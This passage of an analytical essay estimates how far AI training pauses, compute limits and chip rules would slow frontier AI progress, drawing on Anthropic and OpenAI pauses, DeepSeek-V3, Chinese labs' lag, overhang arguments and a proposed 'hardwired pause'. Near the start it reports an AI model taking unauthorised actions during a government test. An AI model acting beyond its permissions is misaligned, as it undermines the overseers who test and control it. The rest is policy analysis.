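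Comparing OpenAI with a rival would not help much either, because Anthropic, the obvious choice, also paused some of its training that summer.

The new safeguards also continue to use compute after the pause. Forlini describes this as a 20% addition to the compute for some parts of training. OpenAI says more narrowly that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, with large differences between jobs. If monitoring did add 20% to all training and the supply of chips were fixed, a run would have a sixth less compute for learning. Based on Ho and colleagues' figures, that would lower capability by 0.168 × ln 1.2, or 0.03 units, about three weeks of progress at the average pace of recent years. The actual setback is probably smaller, since the monitoring covers only part of the work, but it could still be comparable to the setback from the two-week pause.

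### Anthropic's delayed pretraining run

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI and Anthropic were diverging, because Anthropic had just said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that, about two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a British government test.

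This first pause lasted several weeks. Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and two of the unreleased models in METR's investigation finished training between August and October. Anthropic's measured progress over the past year was also about twice as fast as before. But nobody outside the company knows which models the pause affected or when they would have been ready without it.

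The second delay is better documented. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by January. Amodei said no particular incident caused the delay. He called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

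Everything except that one pretraining run could continue. Amodei remarked in a note to the essay that smaller projects will make up for part of the delay, according to the Russian magazine Profile in *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, six weeks of research make training 1.23 times as efficient, so a run that starts in January should produce a better model than the same run would have in November. On the earlier central estimate that methods supply 54% of progress, this research would recover a little over three of the six weeks.

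That estimate assumes that research continues at its usual pace, but Anthropic has been moving people to other work. Profile reports that dozens of specialists had switched to security projects in recent months and that more than 100 others were now following them. Nolan mentions another 150 or so product engineers who had moved to security work since April. These cases give little support to the hope that a pause would free researchers to find better algorithms, because both companies paused to fix their security, which took a lot of skilled labour.

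The delay also can't yet have affected any product. If pretraining takes three months and post-training another two, a model that would have been ready in April 2027 will be ready in late May or June instead, and the delay won't change what Anthropic releases before that spring. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but it had trained them before the postponed run was due to start.

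The share price is also weak evidence that investors expected the delay to do little harm. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by a software developer, points out that Anthropic joined the global indexes of the provider MSCI when trading ended that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy shares whatever they thought of the delay.

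### The 14-day wait

Amodei's essay also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Researchers may use the model immediately for alignment, security and other safety work. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, so that AI cannot speed up its own development faster than people can follow.

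The wait delays the help that a new model gives to the development of its successors. All training continues during the wait, and researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model would double research labour while experiment compute stays the same. By Greenblatt's formula, research would go 68% as fast without the new model as with it, so each 14-day wait would delay algorithmic progress by about four and a half days. A 60-day wait would delay it by 19 days and a 90-day wait by 29.

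Doubling is a generous assumption, because Anthropic recently finished a new model every month or two and each was probably a smaller step. But with new models finished that often, a wait of 60 to 90 days would always keep capability researchers at least one model behind. A 14-day wait would leave them a few weeks with each new model before the next one arrived.

Much depends on what counts as capability research. A tool that finds errors in training code helps with both safety and capabilities, and Anthropic decides how to classify such work. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone who would check the 14 days or publish a log of the jobs that used the new model. Amodei does suggest that an outside evaluator could judge whether work counts as safety or capability research.

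### What outsiders can verify

Tech Trenches makes a more basic objection to the January delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins, and Anthropic itself decides when its security is good enough to go ahead. Outsiders therefore cannot rule out that the run would have slipped anyway, for instance because chips or data were late.

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, is the best evidence that the delay wasn't purely invented. It already said that the company had recently decided to delay pretraining a new frontier base model for more than a month to better protect its weights against theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic rescheduled something. The filing confirms that there was a delay, but not how long it lasted or what Anthropic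 lost as a result.

Events in August also support the objection. Around the time of Anthropic's several-week pause, Axios described it as the company that wasn't slowing down, so outsiders evidently cannot recognise a pause by watching a company's products.

Anthropic has given a rough estimate of what it lost by being cautious, though it delayed a release rather than pausing training. In an October post cited by Tech Trenches, Amodei said that the company held back Mythos from February to June and probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. Anthropic could keep improving its models during that time, so the delay may have slowed AI development as a whole very little, even though it weakened the company's position against competitors.

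### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

American export rules have kept Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips since 2022, so these companies are the longest-running example of AI development with less compute. The most famous result is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, five months after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. The table compares the two models, using the companies' published training figures and test scores from DeepSeek. The costs assume a price of $2 per hour for each chip, the price DeepSeek used.

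| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in total | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Weights used for each token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training text (tokens) | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chip time | 2.8 million hours (H800) | 30.8 million hours (H100) |
| Cost of the chip time | $5.6 million | $62 million |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.5% | 88.6% |
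| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1% | 51.1% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 90.2% | 73.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama model with about a twelfth of the training compute. Training takes roughly six operations per token of text for each weight in use. The two models were trained on similar amounts of text, so nearly all of the saving comes from DeepSeek-V3 using fewer weights per token. It is a mixture of experts, in which a small router selects a few of the network's many sections for each token, whereas Llama uses all its weights every time.

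Other methods helped DeepSeek cope with its H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work so that the chips kept calculating while data travelled between them, and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half as much memory as the usual 16-bit ones. Both models got about the same number of operations from each hour of chip time, so these methods seem to have made up for the slower links and the difficulty of training a mixture of experts.

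The comparison exaggerates the achievement. Mixture of experts was an established method, and Meta had chosen a simpler design to keep its training stable. Amodei offered a fairer comparison in January 2025, quoted in BGR's *DeepSeek isn't as great as it seems*. He said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that DeepSeek had come close to American models 7 to 10 months older. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, costs fall by a factor of about 3 to 4.5 over 7 to 10 months. A model that cost $30 million would then cost $7 million to $11 million, and a slightly weaker one would cost less, so DeepSeek's $5.6 million is close to the trend. Amodei likewise called it an expected point on a curve of falling costs.

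The $5.6 million also covers only the final training of one model, not earlier research or failed experiments. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, and it trained V3 on 2,048 of them. It had fewer chips than OpenAI but far more than the final run needed, so V3 provides little evidence of what a laboratory could discover if a pause also cut its compute for experiments.

V3 is better evidence about the effect of a limit on the size of training runs. It shows that a company allowed to train a new model from scratch can match a much larger run a few months later with a tenth of the compute. The saving came from a new base model with a different design, so DeepSeek could not have achieved it under a ban on new base models.

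### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk. Epoch counts from each model's public release, which probably understates the gap. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the estimate to account for this difference.

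The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, found that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, IFP calculated that this advantage alone should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months.

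Ho and colleagues' figures give a similar result. A 16-fold difference in compute is worth 0.168 × ln 16, or 0.47 units of capability. The frontier gains 0.55 units a year, so the lead should be about ten months, or just over 13 months with the highest value of k in the earlier table. This assumes that a company with 16 times the chips also does training runs 16 times as large, which may not be true.

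IFP estimates that Chinese companies recover about six and a half of those 13 months through distillation, which here means training on large numbers of answers collected from American models, usually against the owners' terms. IFP based this estimate partly on DeepSeek's experiments in distilling its reasoning model R1 into smaller models. The remaining six and a half months are close to Epoch's figure of seven.

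The close match is less convincing than it looks. If the real gap is nine months, as ChinaTalk thinks, then either distillation and all other borrowing account for only four months, or the 13-month figure is too low. ChinaTalk expects the total benefit from following the Americans to exceed six and a half months. IFP also had little evidence, and other estimates of the effect vary a good deal.

The gap could also be small because Chinese companies have more efficient methods, but ChinaTalk doubts this. It cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who argues that there is no particular reason a company with less compute would find better methods first. Companies with more chips can run more experiments. Efficient Chinese methods such as DeepSeek's also spread to American companies, so they can't give Chinese companies a lasting advantage.

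A better test may be under way, because Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect users who harvest it. Anthropic reports early signs that distillers obtain 90% to 99% less data as a result, and OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If IFP is right and the measures keep working, the gap should widen towards 13 months. If it stays at seven months, that would suggest that distillation matters less than IFP thinks or that distillers are getting around the measures.

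They may well leak, because a customer who runs Claude as a coding agent can still see which files it edits and which tests it runs. A rival can train on those actions and check the resulting code automatically. In the largest known campaign, Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges with Claude, targeting software engineering and other long tasks, according to ChinaTalk.

### Why followers are a poor guide to a general pause

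Chinese companies have a sixteenth of their rivals' compute and are only seven months behind, but they kept adding chips and training larger models. A company whose compute is always a sixteenth of the leader's can stay the same distance behind for years. If its training runs stopped growing, it would fall further behind the old trend each month. This is one reason the seven-month gap is not a good estimate of how much a pause on large training runs would delay progress.

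Followers also advance partly because someone else is ahead of them. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after the way a cyclist saves effort by riding close behind another, and it involves much more than distillation. A follower can skip experiments that the leader already found to be dead ends. It can buy datasets and RL tasks later, for a fraction of their original price. It can also pick up techniques through blog posts, conversation or theft.

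If a pause stopped every company at the frontier, followers could keep closing the gap for a while by imitating today's best models. Once they caught up, that source of progress would end. The leaders have no better model to distill from, so they would have to find each new method themselves with whatever experiments the pause allowed.

A pause by American companies alone would fall between these cases. ChinaTalk argues that it would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. For example, if American companies held back each finished model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. The seven-month gap therefore doesn't measure how long China would take to overtake the United States if American companies stopped.

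IFP's figure of 13 months is more useful for a chip shortage that affected everyone, because it leaves out copying. A sixteenfold reduction in compute is four halvings, so each halving would set a company back by a little over three months. That estimate could still be too low, because it takes the methods of the day as given, and a worldwide shortage would also slow the experiments that produce new ones.

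## How long a delay a pause causes and how much is made up afterwards

Nobody has observed a general pause, so any estimate of how much one would delay progress has to rely on growth rates. The result depends more on how the pause ends and how it affects research than on the rates themselves.

### A one-year freeze in the size of training runs

Effective compute is again E = C × A. Suppose training compute, C, normally triples each year and efficiency, A, grows sixfold. On a logarithmic scale, a normal year then adds ln 3 + ln 6 = 1.10 + 1.79 = 2.89. A year in which training runs stay the same size adds only 1.79. Making up the missing 1.10 at the normal pace would take 1.10/2.89 = 0.38 years, so a one-year freeze leaves developers about 4.6 months behind.

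If the freeze also slows research, so that efficiency grows half as fast on the logarithmic scale, the year adds only 0.90, which leaves a shortfall of 1.99 and a delay of 8.3 months. Greenblatt's formula gives about this much slowdown when researchers have a fifth of their former experiment compute.

For other growth rates, let c and a be the yearly logarithmic growth of compute and efficiency, and let f be the fraction of algorithmic progress that continues during the freeze. Then

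delay in months = 12 × (1 − f × a/(c + a)).

The threefold growth in compute is only an illustration. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the two delays become 5.7 and 8.8 months. The table also includes other values.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Delay if research is unaffected | Delay if research runs at half pace |
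|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6× | 4.6 months | 8.3 months |
| 5× | 6× | 5.7 months | 8.8 months |
| 5× | 2.7× | 7.4 months | 9.7 months |
| 5× | 20× | 4.2 months | 8.1 months |
| 1.5× | 6× | 2.2 months | 7.1 months |

The last row covers the possibility, raised by Anthropic's disclosure, that its training runs have grown slowly. If that is typical of the industry, a limit on run size that doesn't restrict research causes very little delay. But in the last column the delay is at least six months at any growth rate, because at least half of all progress is lost. Anyone predicting the delay from a freeze should therefore first find out how many chips researchers will keep.

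The delay could also be shorter than the table shows if chips from cancelled runs go to experiments. With fivefold growth in compute, the 5% speed-up in research estimated earlier would reduce the delay from 5.7 months to 5.4, and the 46% speed-up would reduce it to 2.8. In *Cruxes for overhang*, a post on whether slowing AI leads to faster progress later, AI Impacts is sceptical of this substitution and asks why a company that could easily make more algorithmic progress wasn't already doing so. Greenblatt guesses in *My picture of the present in AI* that algorithms supply perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. On that guess, a one-year freeze would delay progress by 2.4 to 4.8 months without any speed-up from the freed chips.

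### When nobody may train a new model

Under a ban on all training of frontier models, new methods accumulate unused. The models on sale in month 12 are the same as those in month 0, apart from better scaffolds and larger token budgets, so they are nearly a year behind where they would have been.

The gap keeps widening after the ban ends, because training takes time. If a full run takes five months, the first new model appears in month 17, and just before its release the available models are 17 months behind. A company that can resume a run the ban interrupted will fall somewhat less far behind.

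Then much of the gap closes at once. If research continued at its normal pace, the new model uses methods six times as efficient as its predecessor's. If its training run is the old size, the model is 5.7 months behind, the same delay as if the rule had only frozen the size of runs. If the run is as large as it would have been without the pause, the model isn't behind at all. The next table gives the delays for a one-year pause, assuming that compute grows fivefold and efficiency sixfold a year. It leaves out the months that the first new run takes.

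| What the pause does | Delay of available models at its end | Delay once new models use the stored methods | Delay if run sizes also return to their old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezes run size, research unaffected | 5.7 months | 5.7 months | None |
| Freezes run size, research at half pace | 8.8 months | 8.8 months | 3.2 months |
| Stops frontier training, research unaffected | Nearly 12 months | 5.7 months | None |
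| Stops frontier training, research at half pace | Nearly 12 months | 8.8 months | 3.2 months |
| Stops all training, including experiments | Nearly 12 months | 12 months | 6.3 months |

The same pause can thus delay progress by nearly a year or not at all, depending on when the delay is measured. The first column of delays matters to a user who needs a better model in month 12. The last column matters more to someone who wants to know when AI will reach a distant milestone. It is also the least certain, because its figures depend on a company being able to jump straight to the run it would have done without the pause.

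### Chips that pile up during a pause

According to the overhang argument, companies will make such a jump when the rule ends, using all the chips and methods accumulated during the pause in one enormous run. Progress that would have taken years would then arrive within months. Critics of pauses conclude that a pause gains little time and makes the progress that follows more abrupt, and so more dangerous.

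AI Impacts compares two simple scenarios for what happens after a pause. In one, the level of progress that is possible keeps rising during the pause, and companies catch up to it as soon as the rule allows. In the other, progress resumes at its old pace from where it stopped, so each month of pause permanently delays progress by a month. AI Impacts expects the truth to be somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

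According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grows at the same rate, a company whose holdings keep up with the market would have 2.5 times as much compute after a one-year pause. It could then make its next training run 2.5 times as large without running it longer or using a larger share of its chips, which would reduce the 5.7-month delay to 2.4 months. To recover the rest, it would have to run the job twice as long or use twice the share of its chips, which would leave less compute for customers and experiments.

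A pause might also slow growth in the number of chips. Companies buy them partly to train future models, and AI Impacts points out that better models bring in the revenue and investment that pay for more hardware. If the stock grew only 1.5-fold during the year instead of 2.5-fold, 1.8 months of the recovered time would be lost. This effect should be small in a short pause. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the capacity due in the next year is already under construction, and companies can rent it out for inference during the pause. A five-year pause would give investors time to change their plans, though demand for existing models would still support some construction.

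Companies also need practice with large training runs. AI Impacts argues that a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the same company had done one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier, though it can't say how much better. After a two-year pause, returning to the trend would require a run 25 times as large as the last one. Faults that never appeared in smaller runs could ruin it, and data that helped in small trials might help less than expected at the larger size, as Yandex found with its rewritten web pages. A cautious company would probably do an intermediate run first, and if that took five months, full recovery would come five months later.

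How much of the delay is made up depends mostly on how the rule ends. If a government repeals a limit overnight, companies can use all their chips at once. If it raises the limit fivefold each year, run sizes grow at their old pace from the old level, and the 5.7-month delay is permanent. For this reason, AI Impacts recommends planning the end of a limit in advance. The overhang argument is strong against a fixed-term pause with no plan for its end and weak against a limit that rises slowly. An indefinite limit also creates unused potential, but nobody can legally exploit it.

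Historical precedents don't help much. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* suggests the treaty that limited the great powers' navies between the world wars. After it ended in 1936, the United States built 10 battleships and 141 aircraft carriers by the commenter's count, and construction rose almost tenfold in four years. But a world war began in 1939, so this buildup can't be treated simply as a rebound from the treaty. The years under the treaty may be more instructive, because American designers got better performance out of ships within the weight limits, much as AI developers would get more out of each permitted FLOP.

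The chips left over after a pause can run a model as well as train it. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites a 2024 estimate by Amodei that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run millions of copies of it, so a larger stock of chips means a larger sudden effect on the world. Longer reasoning reduces this effect, because the same chips can run only 1% as many copies if each copy uses a hundred times as much inference compute.

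The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favours slowing down but warns in *How to pace the US frontier* that compute not used for capability research could fuel very fast progress if an international agreement collapsed. In its scenario for such an agreement, each side therefore threatens to destroy the other's compute.

### Research assistants that arrive late

The delays above apply if research would otherwise continue at a constant pace. If better models keep making researchers faster, a pause causes a longer delay, because researchers have to go on working with the old models.

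Suppose that without a pause, improving AI assistants would double the pace of research every year. In the first year, researchers would then achieve as much as in 1/ln 2 = 1.44 years at today's pace. If all frontier training pauses for that year, their assistants don't improve, so they keep working at today's pace and achieve exactly 1 year's worth. Without the pause, they would have done that much in 9.1 months, so the pause puts research 2.9 months behind.

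In a two-year pause, researchers do work that would have taken only 15.1 months with improving assistants, so the delay is 8.9 months. Doubling the length of the pause has tripled the delay, which is what people mean by delay compounding. Once new models are available, the delay stops growing in months, but the capability gap keeps widening for as long as progress keeps accelerating.

The yearly doubling is an assumption based on METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast since October 2025. Forecasters have predicted this effect poorly. thezvi recalls that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If the acceleration stops because researchers run short of chips or good ideas, the progress lost because AI assistants arrive late stays small.

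*AI breakout time* uses the same mechanism to argue for pausing early. Each model helps build the next, so going from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous capabilities takes less time than going from 60% to 80%. If governments pause at a higher capability level, they therefore have less time to react to anyone who secretly continues.

### Forecasts for slower growth in compute

The most explicit published forecast of what happens when compute grows more slowly comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assumed that a model's time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithmic progress comes entirely from compute spent on experiments. They also assumed that ideas can get harder to find, so a constant amount of experiment compute produces ever slower progress. After a transition, which they expect to be short, their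 equations become

growth of time horizon = e × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experiment compute),

where the growth rates are logarithmic, e is how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute and r is how strongly algorithms respond to experiments. They use values of about 0.45 for e and 0.95 for r. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, so does the time horizon. If both stop growing, progress eventually stops.

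This implies much longer delays from some pauses than the simple calculation does. Suppose that training and experiment compute normally grow at the same rate. If only training compute is frozen, 0.95/1.95, or 49%, of progress continues, and a year's freeze delays progress by 6.2 months, close to the 5.7 months calculated above. If experiment compute is frozen too, the delay approaches one month for every month of the freeze.

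Whitfill and colleagues modelled a slowdown in compute growth, not a pause. They used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their model, AI would complete month-long software tasks with 50% reliability in 2029 if the old trend continued, but the slowdown delays this to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress needed to reach them falls in the slow period.

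To check the link between compute and time horizon, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A straight line on logarithmic scales fitted fairly well, though time horizon levelled off somewhat among the largest models. Allowing for this increased the forecast delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven. The exact dates deserve little trust because they depend so heavily on a slight bend in a line fitted to two model families.

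The assumption about experiments matters even more. In a variant that also counts human researchers, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, so human labour hardly changes the result. AI labour could change it a lot, but the forecast assumes that AI researchers alone will not drive rapid progress. METR found that progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which is some evidence against this view. Tadepalli suggests that Anthropic gave its researchers more chips, which could reconcile the finding with the forecast, since the forecast treats experiment compute as the source of new methods.

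The AI Futures Project instead studies how much a government could slow progress on purpose. It proposes several rules for American companies. The simplest is a temporary pause in which they must use all their compute to serve outside customers. Engineers could still make inference cheaper, and companies might generate training data in advance to use after the pause. A longer-lasting rule would reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research with public results, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Another would require companies doing AI research to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

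In the group's projections, the last of these rules allows faster progress than the reserved shares do at low levels of capability and slower progress at high levels. AI Futures Project considers that an advantage because it thinks most of the risk comes late. It counts training, experiments and running AI researchers as uses of compute for capability research, so giving that research a smaller share of compute slows all three.

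*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model based partly on the group's scenario, treats research speed as proportional to the square root of research compute, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast. In the model, research also becomes ten times as fast as AI advances from automating software engineering to surpassing the best human experts in every field. That advance takes 18 months at full speed, with half of a company's compute going to capability research. The model assumes that compute doubles every six months whether or not there is a pause.

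These equations give an estimate of how much the reserved shares would slow research. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research would help capabilities about as much as another 5% of compute, so the effective research share falls from Gan's 50% to 10%. Research is 2.2 times slower at first, but the 18 months grow only to about 28. After 14 months the company owns five times as many chips, so a tenth of them equals half of its original number. A rule that limits research to a percentage of compute therefore slows it less as companies grow.

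In Gan's model, the delay from a complete pause depends on when the pause starts. Twelve months without capability research at the start of the 18-month stretch would postpone its end by only about five months, because research capacity doubles during the pause and companies then work twice as fast. The same pause in month 15 would postpone it by about ten and a half months, because only three months of work remain to be sped up. If chips stopped accumulating during the pause, the delay would be the full twelve months in both cases. The shorter delays illustrate the overhang argument, and they depend on Gan's assumption that companies go on buying chips as fast as ever.

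Growing compute also makes a pause harder to protect. In Gan's example, a country six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader, so it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The AI Futures Project's estimate for China is about the same, and it concludes that the United States could gain at most about a year by slowing down alone. But if both countries in Gan's example stop for two years while their chips accumulate, the follower could then catch up in secret in 5.7 months. Gan calls these numbers illustrative, so they are not a forecast of what China could do.

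### How a fixed limit on compute weakens

A limit on training compute also restricts capability less as methods improve, even if nobody breaks it. If a model needed ten times the permitted compute when the rule began, and efficiency grows sixfold a year, a developer can match that model within the limit after ln 10/ln 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. Matching a model that needed a hundred times the limit takes 31 months. To hold capability constant, regulators would have to lower a limit of 10^26 FLOP to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two.

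The tenfold reduction takes longer if methods improve more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues estimate from time horizons that efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year (confidence interval roughly 2-fold to 37-fold). At 3.5-fold, the reduction takes 22 months, and at the older estimate of 2.7-fold it takes 28. The limit itself may also slow the improvement. 15 months would become 29 if the slowdown were in the same proportion as in Forethought's historical estimate, where the doubling time rises from 7 months to 13.

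Developers can also get more from a permitted model by using more compute to run it. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can reach frontier-level performance through repeated attempts, longer reasoning and agent scaffolds, none of which a training limit restricts. On tasks where a model can check its work, such as hacking exercises, the extra inference could offset about a year of the limit's effect. Larger inference budgets help little on tasks where a model can't check its work, so the paper overstates its case when it calls these methods the dominant way of producing frontier capability today.

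Enforcement also becomes harder as the facility needed for a given capability shrinks. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an analysis of how governments could enforce an agreement, concludes that some tasks would remain manageable, such as keeping registered chips from leaving the control system, but finding hidden facilities would not. A data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to miss, but one with a few hundred could be in any office building.

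### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause" that might last ten years. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and would make inference-only chips instead. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher and one of the researchers, explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that such a chip restricts the operations that training needs and specialises in those that inference needs. Some designs would build the architecture and weights of one approved model into the chip.

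Such chips already exist, but few companies want hardware that becomes obsolete with the next model. A pause would remove that drawback. As inference-only chips became plentiful, governments would retire the older ones, except perhaps for some in internationally supervised research centres. The plan relies on a supply chain with very few suppliers. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, and it gets its mirrors from a single German company.

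A ten-year pause seems hard to reconcile with a limit that a model ten times too large can come under in 15 months. Three of the researchers qualify the figure in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, writing that the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. William Fithian, a statistician in the group, estimates in Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. The table shows how many chips of the same kind would be needed to repeat that run at later dates in the same amount of time.

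| Yearly growth in efficiency | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6× | 2,800 | 13 | Less than 1 |
| 2.7× | 14,000 | 700 | 5 |
| 1.5× | 44,000 | 13,000 | 1,700 |
| 1.25× | 64,000 | 33,000 | 11,000 |

Sixfold annual growth in efficiency can't continue for ten years, because it would implausibly let a single chip train a frontier model in five months in 2036. But if growth came close to that, no pause could last ten years. If inspectors could reliably find any group of 1,000 or more hidden chips but nothing smaller, a pause would be safe for two and a half years at sixfold growth. For a pause to last ten years, efficiency would have to grow by less than about 1.6-fold a year. Training something better than Astra would take more chips, which gives the inspectors some margin, but an evader willing to wait for years could manage with fewer.

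The hardwired pause could plausibly slow efficiency gains that much, because it would take away the chips researchers need for experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, a hundredfold cut in experiment compute makes algorithmic progress 7.9 times slower, so efficiency would grow 1.25-fold a year instead of sixfold, as in the last row of the table. If labour replaced compute more easily, with an elasticity of 2, efficiency would still grow about 1.9-fold a year, and Astra's run would need fewer than 200 chips after a decade. The ten-year claim therefore depends on how well researchers could work without experiments, helped by AI assistants that would still run on chips designed to run them cheaply. Economists have not been able to establish how well labour can replace experiments.

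The early years are the weak point, because the existing chips could support a great deal of research and training until the new ones replace them. Governments would need a nearly complete register of chips and reliable ways to check what their owners do with them. Fithian expects registration to be manageable because such expensive equipment appears extensively in sales and tax records, but concedes that the tools for checking how chips are used are still under development.

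A hardwired pause would cause a far longer delay than any of the one-year freezes, and companies could make up less of it afterwards. When the pause ended, they would have large stocks of chips that can't train a model. Manufacturers would have to go back to making chips that can, and assembling enough for a frontier run could take years, even with buildings and power connections ready.
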